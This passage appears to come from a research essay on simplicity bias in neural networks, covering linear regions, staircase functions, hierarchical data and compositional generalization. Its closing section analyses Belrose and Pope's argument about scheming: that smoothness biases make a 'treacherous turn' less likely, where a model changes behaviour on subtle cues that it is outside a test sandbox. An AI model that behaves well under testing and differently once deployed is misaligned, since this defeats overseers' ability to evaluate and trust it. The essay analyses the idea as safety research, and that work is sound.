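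Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, reaching 95–98% accuracy on new images. The number of regions along a line started close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training and then recovered. It stayed within a small factor of the number of units throughout.

Digit recognition may not need many regions, so a second study tried tasks where more regions should help. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) reports training a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to memorize random labels for points in a plane. The network started with about 4,600 regions, close to the prediction of 96²/2, and that number grew only by a small factor over 2,000 passes through the data. When the task became too hard, training failed instead of producing many more regions. The size of the starting weights also had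 little effect on the number of regions.

This is good evidence that ordinary training does not discover anything like the repeated tent map by itself, but weaker evidence that trained functions are simple. The bound in the second study shows that depth adds few regions on average, but it still allows an enormous number of regions when a network has many inputs, because it is the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, divided by a factorial. A function with few regions can still change abruptly, since a ramp from 0 to 1 needs only two bends however steep it is. The experiments also used small networks, with no residual connections or attention.

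*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) proposes a measure that deals with part of this problem by averaging the density of linear regions near the data over small random changes to the weights. A sawtooth that depends on precisely set weights would therefore score lower than it would on an exact count of its pieces, and regions far from the data would add little to the score.

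### Functions that gradient descent cannot find

In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved that gradient descent on a deep network makes almost no progress towards a function if even very wide three-layer networks can't do noticeably better on it than a network that always outputs zero. This holds even if the deep network could represent the function perfectly.

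Their main example turns the tent map into a yes-or-no task. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal strips whose correct answers alternate between +1 and −1. At the start of training, the gradient for each weight is essentially the correct answer multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight, averaged over all inputs. That sensitivity varies slowly, so it is almost the same in neighbouring strips, where the answers have opposite signs, and the contributions nearly cancel. If the sensitivity has a slope of at most 1 and n is 30, the remaining gradient is less than a billionth. Each update is then so small that the network hardly changes, and the next gradient is tiny too. Scaling up the gradient would not help in practice, because a computer with limited precision would round it to zero.

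So the same rapid variation that makes the function hard for shallow networks to approximate also makes it hard for gradient descent to learn. However, the theorem assumes that the gradient is averaged exactly over all inputs, whereas practical training estimates it from small batches. Malach and colleagues note that specially designed networks trained on one example at a time can carry out any efficient learning algorithm, so a similar theorem for that case would have to rest on unproved assumptions. The theorem also keeps the number of inputs fixed while the function becomes more complex, and it requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Malach and colleagues believe it could be extended.

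The result does not cover Eldan and Shamir's functions either. Two-layer networks cannot approximate these functions closely but can apparently do better than a trivial guess, which may be enough for gradient descent to start making progress. Malach and colleagues left open whether deeper networks can learn them accurately. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a deep learner can efficiently learn some hierarchical functions that networks of fixed depth, under stated conditions, cannot approximate closely.

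Hanin and Rolnick represent the difference between capacity and learning as three nested sets of functions. The largest contains every function a network can express, the next contains those gradient descent has a real chance of learning, and the smallest contains those that random starting weights usually produce. In their experiments, the number of linear regions in trained networks was close to the number at the start of training and far below the maximum the networks could express.

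The feedback given during training also affects what a network can learn. In Malach and colleagues' example, the network is trained only on the final answer. If training also supplied the correct output of every tent, each copy would only have to learn a function with one bend and slopes of ±2, and the alternating strips would no longer hide the signal. Intermediate results helped transformers learn parity in the same way.

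## How learned features change which functions are easy

In those cases someone supplied the intermediate results. A network can sometimes find them itself, if the final answer contains some information about them. Once one layer computes a useful feature, later layers can use it instead of the raw input, and a function that was complicated in terms of the raw input may be simple in terms of the feature.

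The standard explanation of spectral bias leaves out learned features because it assumes that the weights barely move. The features then stay as the random starting weights made them, and training only changes how much each one contributes to the output. Theorists call this lazy training. It is a kernel method, which means it fits a weighted sum of features fixed before training. For a kernel method, how hard a function is to learn depends on the function's form in the raw input and stays the same throughout training.

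### Staircases

Suppose there are d inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the correct answer depends on only three of them. The network has to discover which three. Compare two possible answers:

f(x) = x₁x₂x₃
g(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The function g takes longer to write and contains all of f, yet it is much easier to learn. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) explains why, using the same pair of functions with one more input.

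In g, the input x₁ correlates with the answer, so gradient descent soon increases the weights on it. Across all inputs, x₂ doesn't correlate with the answer, but it does on those where x₁ = 1, because there g equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃. A unit that switches on only when x₁ = 1 therefore gets a clear gradient for x₂, and a unit that responds to both x₁ and x₂ gets one for x₃. Functions like g are called staircases because learning each term provides a gradient for learning the next.

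In f, no single input or pair of inputs correlates with the answer. Finding x₁ would not help, because the remaining product x₂x₃ does not correlate with x₂ or x₃ alone. The network has to find all three inputs together, from a very weak signal. For a product of k of the d inputs, the gradient's initial correlation with the right inputs scales as d^(−(k−1)/2). With 1,000 inputs, this correlation is about 1 for x₁ alone and 0.001 for x₁x₂x₃.

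Abbe and colleagues measure this difficulty with a number called the leap. To find it, we write the function as a sum of products, put the products in some order, and count how many new inputs each one adds. The leap is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes the largest count as small as possible. The leap is 1 for g and 3 for f. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the counts are 1, 2 and 4, so the leap is 4.

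They conjecture that a network trained on one fresh example per step needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. They also prove that a kernel method needs at least about d^D examples, where D is the number of inputs in the longest product. With d = 1,000, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Function | Leap | Examples with learned features | Examples with fixed features |
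|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10³ | 10⁹ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Full staircase up to x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |

Adding x₁x₂x₃ to the product of six inputs makes the function a billion times easier for a neural network to learn, but no easier for a kernel method.

Sensitivity does not predict this order. Average degree, which equals total influence for functions with outputs of ±1, is 3.5 for the six-term staircase and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. The staircase is slightly more complex by that measure, but it takes only a thousandth as many examples to learn.

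Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 units on 100 inputs. The target was x₁ plus the product of the first 5 inputs, the product of the first 9 and the product of the first 14. The error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned the next product. Learning took roughly d steps for x₁, d³ for each of the first two products and d⁴ for the last, as predicted from their leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

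The general formula is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved it only for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, learned by two-layer networks that are trained one layer at a time with some extra steps. The formula also assumes that the function depends on only a few inputs. A function that depends on many can be hard to learn even if its leap is 1, because the network may be able to identify the relevant inputs from the single-input terms and still find a long parity over those inputs just as hard to fit. The leap can also overstate the difficulty for other algorithms. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a version for learners that can transform the labels first, and shows that this version is never larger than the original.

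### Features built from features

With a staircase, the network learns one raw input after another. With a third layer, a network can also learn a complicated feature and then a complicated function of that feature. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) studies targets of the form g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in d inputs, such as a scaled version of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + …, and g is a polynomial of degree q in the single number p(x).

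A kernel method needs about d^(kq) examples for such a target, while the three-layer network needs about d^k. With 1,000 inputs, a quadratic p and a cubic g, the kernel method needs about 10¹⁸ examples and the network about a million. The network's requirement doesn't depend on q, so learning the whole function takes about as many examples as learning its inner feature. For quadratic features, an earlier proof by Nichani and colleagues required d⁴ examples, and the newer d² is the best that any method could achieve.

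In the first stage of training, the lower part of the network tries to fit the final answers. It is too simple to fit them fully, but it ends up computing p because the low-degree part of g(p) is nearly proportional to p. This is because p is a sum of many independent terms and so roughly follows a bell curve. In the second stage, the upper part fits g as a curve in one variable. If g(p) were p², the first stage would have almost no signal from which to learn p, because a number that follows a bell curve centred on zero is uncorrelated with its own square. The proof also requires inputs that follow a bell curve and a feature p spread over many directions.

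*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many examples a network needs to learn each stage of a target function. In one example, the target reduces d inputs to √d numbers, applies a cubic polynomial to each, adds the results into one number h and outputs a smooth function of h. A three-layer network needs about d^1.5 examples to find the √d numbers and build h from them, or about 32,000 when d is 1,000. Learning the final function of h then takes a number of examples that hardly grows with d. For the same d, a kernel method needs about a million examples to learn even the quadratic part of the target.

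A more recent theory starts from the idea that simplicity is relative to the current features. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) replaces gradient descent with an explicit procedure for each layer. For every pair of current features, the procedure multiplies the two features and the label together and averages the product over the examples. It keeps the combinations of features with the strongest pattern in the table of these averages, passes them through random nonlinear units, and repeats the process on the outputs.

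Consider the target

y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

with inputs of ±1. The average is 1 for the pairs x₁, x₂ and x₃, x₄, and 0 for every other pair. The procedure therefore keeps combinations such as x₁ + x₂, whose square is 2 + 2x₁x₂, so the next layer can use a = x₁x₂ and b = x₃x₄. In those features the target is a + b + ab, which has degree 2 instead of 4. If the target were x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, every average would be 0 and the procedure would find nothing.

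Each layer therefore selects features that help predict the label and are simple relative to the previous layer. Dandi and colleagues derived this procedure from the early stages of training that starts with very small weights. With few examples and training steps, it was more accurate on photographs of animals and vehicles than training each layer by gradient descent. This makes it a plausible model of how features first appear, but it is less informative about the end of a long training run.

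### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates artificial data structured more like text or pictures than polynomials of random numbers are. Each example starts as a class label. A rule replaces the label with one of m short strings, chosen at random, each s symbols long. Further rules replace each of those symbols in the same way, for L levels in total. The network receives only the final string, which has s^L symbols, and has to name the label.

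The m alternatives for a symbol are its synonyms, since swapping one for another never changes the label. No string can come from two different symbols, so a learner who knew the rules could work backwards to the label without error.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with more than L layers needed about

n × m^L

examples, where n is the number of classes. With 32 classes, pairs of symbols, eight synonyms and four levels, this is about 131,000 examples, although there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs. Two-layer networks learned the task only when trained on a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks with lazy training also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the tree. Depth therefore helped only when the network learned features.

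Cagnetta and colleagues tested what the deep networks had learned by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much the second layer's output changed. The output stopped changing at about the number of training examples the network needed to classify new strings correctly. By treating synonyms alike, the network in effect replaces each group of s symbols with one, leaving an easier problem of the same kind with a string s times shorter.

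Low sensitivity cannot explain this success, because the label depends on every symbol in the input, and changing a single symbol can change the label. The task is learnable because each short string of symbols correlates weakly with the label, and synonyms have the same correlation. Each level of random choice between a string and the label weakens this correlation, which multiplies the number of examples needed by m. If the rules removed these correlations, the simplicity of each step would not help the network find the steps.

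*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that a deep network can learn the model with about m^L examples. The network has one layer per level of the tree, groups the symbols exactly as the tree does, and is trained one layer at a time. It is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially more examples.

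The training target can matter even more than depth. Language models learn by predicting tokens, and in the random hierarchy model a token carries little information about the upper levels of the tree. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) studies networks that instead predict their own features for a nearby part of the input. Once such a network has grouped the lowest-level synonyms, it can use the groups as new symbols and find the next level from them. Each level is as easy to learn as the first, because the predicted symbol is always equally close in the tree.

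With a vocabulary of v = 32 symbols per level, 32 classes and m = 8, the formulas give, apart from constants and logarithms:

| What the network predicts | Formula | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class label | n × m^L | 131,000 | 537 million |
| A hidden token | v × m^(L+1) | 1.05 million | 4.3 billion |
| Its own features | v × m³ | 16,000 | 16,000 |

The proof for the last row applies to a clustering algorithm, not a neural network, and the algorithm recovers every level except the label. But Korchinski and colleagues also trained a network built on the same principle, and the resources it needed grew as m to the power 2.9, close to the predicted exponent of 3. The same hierarchy can therefore be easy or very hard to learn, depending on whether training lets the network use the features it already has.

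Other extensions use more realistic data and networks. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) makes some of the lowest-level rules much more common than others, just as some words are in real text. Once there was enough data, a transformer's error in predicting the next token fell at the same rate as it did without this change. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in a GPT-2-style transformer trained on such data, correlations among the activations reflect the hidden tree across the layers. Real language is still messier, because its sentences do not all share one tree and many phrases are ambiguous.

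### What trained networks represent

A network can learn a simple feature and a complex one equally well and still represent them very differently. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network with 32 binary inputs and two outputs. One output had to copy a single input, and the other had to give the parity of four other inputs. The network learned to compute both perfectly, even on new inputs.

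Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The copied input explained far more than the parity. When they plotted the layer's activity along its two main directions of variation, the points formed two clusters that matched the copied input, and the parity was almost invisible. Someone who inspected only those directions might conclude that the network only copied the input.

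Part of the gap between the easy feature and parity arises because the network learns the easy feature first. Training on parity first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute parity through many intermediate features, which the original measurement did not include. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four inputs and also trained on parity first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases parity had a slightly larger share. Similar biases appeared in transformers and image networks, though some combinations of design and task reversed them. A feature's share of a network's activity is therefore poor evidence of how much the feature matters to the output.

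When either of two features is enough to predict the label, a network may not learn the more complex one at all. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes a test of this that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each image combines a handwritten MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. A 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. Shah and colleagues found that networks relied entirely on the digit, the simpler feature, and that larger networks and several standard remedies did not change this.

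A repetition of the test, reported in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), supports the result. Randomizing the digits reduced accuracy to 48.05%, about the level of guessing, while randomizing the photographs left it at 99.85%. More data of the same kind would probably not make the network use the photographs. According to Marty and colleagues, a network switches to a more complex rule when that rule avoids enough corrections, and here predictions based on the digit already need none.

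Yunis got networks to use the photographs, but only by blocking the simpler solution. After training a small network normally, Yunis identified the three input directions that each layer amplified most, then trained a new network on the same task without letting it use those directions. Yunis repeated this for many rounds, forbidding more directions each time. In the early rounds, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error rate above 60%.

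The networks were therefore able to learn from the photographs all along. In ordinary training, the gradient becomes very small once the network can use the digit to answer correctly, so further training does little to teach it a second feature. The later networks also made more errors on ordinary test images, as one would expect if the photographs are harder to classify than the digits.

Networks learn to use the photograph without such blocking when the labels require it. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, paired each digit with two kinds of photograph and took the label from the photograph. The digit 1, for example, appeared only with cars and cats. Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph, including ones it had never seen. When the digit was 1, the network predicted "car" or "cat" 99.73% of the time, whatever the photograph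 showed. When a 1 appeared with a dog, it predicted "cat" 99% of the time. The network used the digit to narrow the options to two and the photograph to choose between them.

This network learned the complex feature despite a preference for simple ones, but that preference determined how the network used it. The network's rule gives the same answers as the rule "name what is in the photograph" on the training data, and different answers only on new combinations.

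### When the features already exist

A pretrained model begins a new task with features from its earlier training, so how easily it learns a new behaviour depends on how many of the necessary features it already has. In the 2025 analysis by Dandi and colleagues, almost all the examples go into finding h, and a new function of h would need very few. Fu, Nichani and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* that after a three-layer network has learned several nonlinear features for one task, it can efficiently learn a different function of the same features. The number of training examples needed therefore depends on what the learner already has, as complexity does in Ebtekar and colleagues' proposal.

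Engineers often fine-tune large models with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. This would work well if new behaviours mostly recombined existing features. Yunis offers some indirect support. In networks for images, speech and text, removing the weaker half of the directions in nearly every weight matrix had little effect on performance. Copies of a network that were trained separately after the early part of training also shared their strongest directions. Yunis suggests that these results may help explain why LoRA can replace full fine-tuning, but does not test the idea directly.

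More training does not always give a model better features for the next task. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that when a two-layer network starts from very small weights, its important units soon line up along a few directions, however many units it has. For data with a pattern like XOR, this simplicity bias becomes stronger late in training. They therefore predicted that features from the middle of training would transfer better than those from the end, and their experiments on paired digits and photographs supported this.

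Du's network shows how uneven the inherited features can be. On the full test set, which mixed familiar and new combinations of digits and photographs, it named the right object only 49% of the time. Du then retrained only the last layer on data with the same mix, so that the network had to rely on the features it already had. Accuracy rose to 68%, still well below the 88% of a network trained on the photographs alone. Yet even before retraining, Du's network correctly distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time, nearly as often as the other network (98%). Learning to tell vehicles from animals would have been very easy for this network, whereas telling cars from trucks apparently required features that its last hidden layer did not fully provide.

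## When networks recombine known parts correctly

Compositional generalization is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that a network has seen only in other combinations. *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of understanding "red circle" after seeing only red squares and blue circles. Du's network failed to generalize in this way when it classified a dog with the digit 1, a pairing absent from its training data, as "cat".

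Every deep network computes a composed function, which is much easier than generalizing compositionally. A network that correctly answers "add 5, then add 1" for the numbers 20 to 99 might have stored 80 answers. It generalizes compositionally only if it can also combine "add 5" correctly with an operation that was never paired with "add 5" in training.

Reusing parts usually takes a shorter program than storing every combination, so a bias towards short programs would help networks recombine parts. But the low-level measures of simplicity can explain a network's success only if the recombining solution is also simpler by those measures and training finds it for that reason.

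### Counting the codes

Suppose a network has to describe nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, using two symbols that can each be 0, 1 or 2. There are nine possible descriptions, so there are 9! = 362,880 one-to-one codes. A code is compositional if one symbol always gives the colour and the other always gives the shape. There are two ways to choose which symbol gives the colour, six ways to match its values to the colours and six ways to match the other symbol's values to the shapes, so 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 codes are compositional, or one in 5,040.

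Ren, Galkin and colleagues use this kind of counting to connect compositional codes with program length. Picking out one of the 362,880 codes takes about 18.5 bits, while picking out one of the 72 takes about 6.2. Adding a third attribute with three values raises these figures to about 93 and 10.3 bits. Most non-compositional codes therefore need much longer descriptions, but a few have short ones. For example, we could number the objects from 0 to 8, add 1 (turning 8 into 0) and write the result in base 3. A one-line program can do this, yet the first symbol depends on both colour and shape, because adding 1 sometimes carries into it.

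The training examples alone cannot tell a network which kind of code to learn. Suppose it sees these four:

- red circle: 00
- blue square: 11
- green star: 22
- red square: 01

Only one compositional code fits the examples, and it determines the descriptions of the other five objects. But 5! = 120 one-to-one codes fit the same examples, so a network that describes the other five correctly must have a bias towards compositional codes.

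### Why compositional codes are learned faster

Ren and Sutherland argue in *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics* (2024) that gradient descent usually has such a bias. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes the experiment behind this argument. Two colours and two shapes combine to make four objects, and each object is given a two-bit description. There are 256 ways to assign the descriptions. In 24 of them every object has a different description, and eight of those are compositional. Ren trained the same network, from the same starting weights, on each of the 256 assignments.

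The network learned the compositional codes faster than the other 16 one-to-one codes. It learned fastest when every object had the same description, though such a code is useless for telling objects apart. Across all 256 codes, the correlation between the length of a code's description and the time the network took to learn it was about 0.65.

Ren attributes the difference to how learning one example changes the network's answers for others. When the network learns the description of a blue box, its answers for the blue circle and the red box also shift, because each shares an attribute with the blue box. In a compositional code, blue always has the same bit, so learning the blue box helps with the blue circle. In the other one-to-one codes, more of these shifts make the answers worse, and training has to undo them.

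These are the spillovers that cause spectral bias, and we can calculate their effect in the same way. Suppose that a correction of 1 to one object's answer shifts the answer by 0.5 for objects that share one attribute and by 0.25 for the object that shares none. The total correction that the blue box receives then depends on what the bit represents:

| What the bit represents | Total correction |
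|---|---|
| Nothing (it is the same for every object) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25 |
| Colour | 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| XOR of colour and shape | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25 |

With these numbers, the network learns constant bits fastest, and it learns colour three times as fast as XOR. This is the order Ren observed, because each of the 16 slower one-to-one codes has exactly one XOR bit.

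An XOR bit also has a total influence of 2, while a bit that copies the colour or shape has a total influence of 1. Sensitivity therefore separates the compositional codes from the other one-to-one codes just as well as description length does. The experiment is good evidence that the network tends to use compositional codes, but it cannot show whether their short description length or their low sensitivity is the reason.

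The preference also depends on the network and the training method. In fully connected networks, the correlation between description length and learning time ranged from 0.44 to 0.69. In a small residual network that took images as input, it was 0.67 in one setting and undetectable in another. When Ren trained that network with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, the correlation became negative (−0.51 and −0.29 for two ways of measuring error), so shorter codes tended to take longer to learn.

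Ren, Galkin and colleagues tried to strengthen the preference by repeated self-distillation. A student network first learns to reproduce its teacher's internal code for each image, then trains on the real task and becomes the next teacher. If the teacher gives several symbols similar probabilities, it supplies different symbols on different passes, which makes them hard to learn. Symbols that the teacher uses consistently are easier to learn, and these are more likely to belong to a compositional code.

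They tested this on pictures of coloured objects, where the network had to predict a quantity that depended on the object's size and the colours of the object, floor and wall. The test pictures contained combinations of these attributes that were missing from training. Self-distillation alone did not improve the predictions, and neither did a layer that pushed the network's internal code towards separate symbols. Using both significantly improved the predictions and made the internal code match the true attributes more closely.

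### Starting weights, composing and memorizing

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether pressure towards small weights makes a network recombine parts. The transformers read a sequence containing a number from 20 to 99 followed by two tokens, each standing for an operation. Token 1 means "add 5", 2 means "add 1", 3 means "subtract 2" and 4 means "subtract 8". So 23 followed by 1 and 2 should give 29.

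Of the 16 ordered pairs of operations, 14 appeared in training with the correct answers. The pair 3, 4 appeared with a deliberately wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10, and the pair 4, 3 never appeared. For the missing pair, a network would answer x − 10 if it had learned each operation separately, or x − 6 if it had learned to ignore their order.

Zhang and colleagues varied the typical size of the random starting weights and the number of layers. In one comparison of two-layer networks, the typical starting weight in a layer with 400 inputs was 0.05 in one network and about 0.008 in the other. The results fell into three groups:

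- With small starting weights, networks tended to compose the operations and answer x − 10.
- With larger ones, they tended to answer x − 6, in some settings nearly 100% of the time.
- With large starting weights and many layers, accuracy fell below 90% even on pairs from the training data.

The same trend appeared in GPT-2, a standard transformer design. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates, kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers, and then averaged over three random starts. The results therefore show how high each accuracy can get in a setting, rather than how high it is likely to be in a single run.

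The networks computed the two answers differently. With larger starting weights, the first layer merged the two operation tokens, giving the pairs 3, 4 and 4, 3 nearly the same representation, and the second layer combined that representation with the number. With small starting weights, the first layer combined the number with each operation separately, and the second layer merged the results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small starting weights has to enlarge them to fit the data, and that learning four operations requires less weight growth than learning a separate rule for each of the ten unordered pairs.

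The size of the starting weights predicted which answer the networks would give, but program length does not clearly predict either answer. One short program applies the operations in turn except when 3 comes just before 4. Another makes the exception whenever 3 and 4 appear together. The two programs are about equally long and fit the training data equally well, but they give different answers for the pair missing from that data.

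However, small starting weights may help by forcing the network to build features, whatever its final weight norm, because large ones encourage lazy training. Zhang and colleagues judged the complexity of the trained networks mainly by whether their weights lined up in a few directions, which happened in the networks that recombined known parts correctly.

A separate experiment on three-layer networks varied weight decay while keeping the starting size fixed, and left both 3, 4 and 4, 3 out of training. Stronger weight decay made networks more likely to compose correctly, which is better evidence that pressure towards small weights matters in itself. Higher learning rates had the same effect. This may be partly because the networks were trained with AdamW, which usually multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so a higher learning rate also strengthens the decay.

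Zhang and colleagues then used three established tests, including SCAN and COGS. SCAN asks a network to carry out written commands. In their version, "turn left" appeared only by itself in training but was part of longer commands in the test. COGS tests whether a network can work out the meaning of new kinds of sentence. On both tests, networks with small starting weights and strong weight decay consistently did better than those with large starting weights and weak decay. With 20,000 training examples on COGS, both kinds of network scored over 99% on familiar kinds of sentence but still differed significantly on new kinds, so accuracy on familiar kinds was not enough to tell which network could recombine what it had learned.

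In the third test, PrOntoQA, networks judge whether a chain of reasoning is correct. As the amount of data grew, networks with large starting weights and weak decay at first took longer to train, then trained faster and generalized better. Zhang and colleagues think that these networks memorized small datasets and switched to reasoning when there was too much to memorize. Networks with small starting weights and decay ten times as strong trained faster and did better with the same amount of data. All three tests changed starting weights and decay together, so they cannot show how much each contributed.

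### From early failures to success with scale

SCAN first became known as evidence that networks recombine known parts badly. Lake and Baroni introduced it in 2018 and concluded that the recurrent networks of the time could generalize, but not systematically. Dziri and colleagues later found similar limits in large language models, which often failed to multiply multi-digit numbers even though they could do the individual steps. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues in which larger models, fine-tuned to translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning, generally did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse.

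These results are now mostly of historical interest. Current models can write out long chains of intermediate steps or run code, and they solve problems with far more steps than those tests required. The old failures still show that a network can handle each part correctly and fail to combine them, but they do not set a limit on what networks can learn.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied how ordinary ReLU networks come to recombine parts. For each task, they built a small network by adding together a few modules, which were grids of weights, at varying strengths. The trained network received an input and a description of the task, and had to predict the small network's output. They tested it on combinations of modules that were missing from training.

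With 16 modules and three per task, networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 (1 is perfect) on new combinations of modules. They did so with six kinds of task description, including plain instructions, scrambled codes and sets of worked examples. Larger networks did better, although they also had more capacity to memorize.

Redhardt and colleagues attribute correct recombination to a preference for solutions of low algorithmic complexity. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, but 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32, so memorizing every combination quickly becomes impractical. They proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. This supports measuring simplicity by something like circuit size, and their explanation does not depend on the solution being smooth or having a small weight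 norm. But the proof shows only that a small solution exists, and they leave open when gradient descent is guaranteed to find it.

The networks that succeeded had also learned features that made the modules easy to identify. When the task description was a set of worked examples, a linear function of the third layer's features identified the modules well, with a score of 0.90, while a linear function of the description itself could not identify them at all. Across the experiments, networks that represented the modules more clearly also recombined them better. Some networks failed even when given the modules directly, because their deeper layers lost this information.

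Success also depended on which combinations appeared in training. Networks did worse when a module was missing or rare, and when the modules fell into separate groups that never mixed. Redhardt and colleagues proved that when the groups are separate, different families of tasks can agree on all the training data. A simplicity bias would still favour some answer for tasks that combine modules from different groups, but the training data would not determine whether that answer was correct.

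More data was also not enough by itself in experiments on images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) controlled which combinations of visual properties a network saw in training. Accuracy dropped by 27–95% on new combinations in basic settings, and adding more images of the training combinations did not solve the problem. Training on a wider range of properties and combinations did help. Where a network's features for the different properties add together, two combinations for each value of a property are enough for perfect generalization. As in the experiments by Redhardt and colleagues, a simple relation between features made recombination easy, but the network needed varied data to learn those features.

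### Teaching language models to combine skills

A pretrained language model already has many skills, so later training may only need to teach it to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that transform strings of text. They found that reinforcement learning taught models to compose functions they had already learned. They count this as a new skill, in answer to critics who argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing strategies more often.

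A large model may have seen the combined skill somewhere in its pretraining data, and this is hard to rule out. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoided this problem by pretraining a transformer only on known chains of simple symbol replacements. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct final answers, without feedback on the steps. The trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the improvement then stopped.

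Networks trained only with rewards for final answers learned almost nothing about long parities. Such rewards probably worked here because the model could already do the simple steps and occasionally combined them correctly by chance, so training could reinforce the correct combinations. Like a staircase function, the task became learnable once the model had learned part of the solution.

Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, separate learning to combine skills from learning to handle longer problems. They used the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Any solution is a tree of smaller calculations, so they could track a model's success on each shape of tree during reinforcement learning. The models also succeeded in games with more numbers than they had seen in training. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise attributes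 reinforcement learning's gains on unfamiliar tasks to recombining reusable skills.

Training on worked examples can also teach models to compose, if the examples leave no simpler explanation. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tested models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on two-step problems, giving them 64 attempts at each. After training on one-step problems or randomly chosen two-step ones, the models solved at most 2.2%. After training on 100 two-step examples chosen to rule out shortcuts, they solved 17.0%, 18.3% and 25.4% respectively.

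If networks are biased towards short programs, we would expect both results. When a supposedly two-step example can be solved in one step, the model can fit it with the shorter rule and doesn't need to learn composition. The same bias can therefore help or prevent recombination, depending on the examples. When the researchers kept the total number of examples at 100 but gradually replaced the good ones with ones that had shortcuts, performance on two-step problems fell steadily.

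## Does a bias towards smooth functions rule out sudden betrayal?

Belrose and Pope make their low-frequency argument in two sentences near the end of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They state the bias towards smooth functions and add that a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically "in response to subtle cues indicating it is not in a sandbox" (a closed test environment). They offer this as one of several brief points and promise to discuss it more fully later. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but they base this estimate mostly on their criticism of the arguments for expecting scheming.

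Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Networks favour low-frequency functions.
2. The bias still holds in large trained models, in whichever coordinates make a treacherous turn abrupt.
3. A treacherous turn is a large change in behaviour caused by a small change in the input.
4. Training therefore disfavours treacherous turns.

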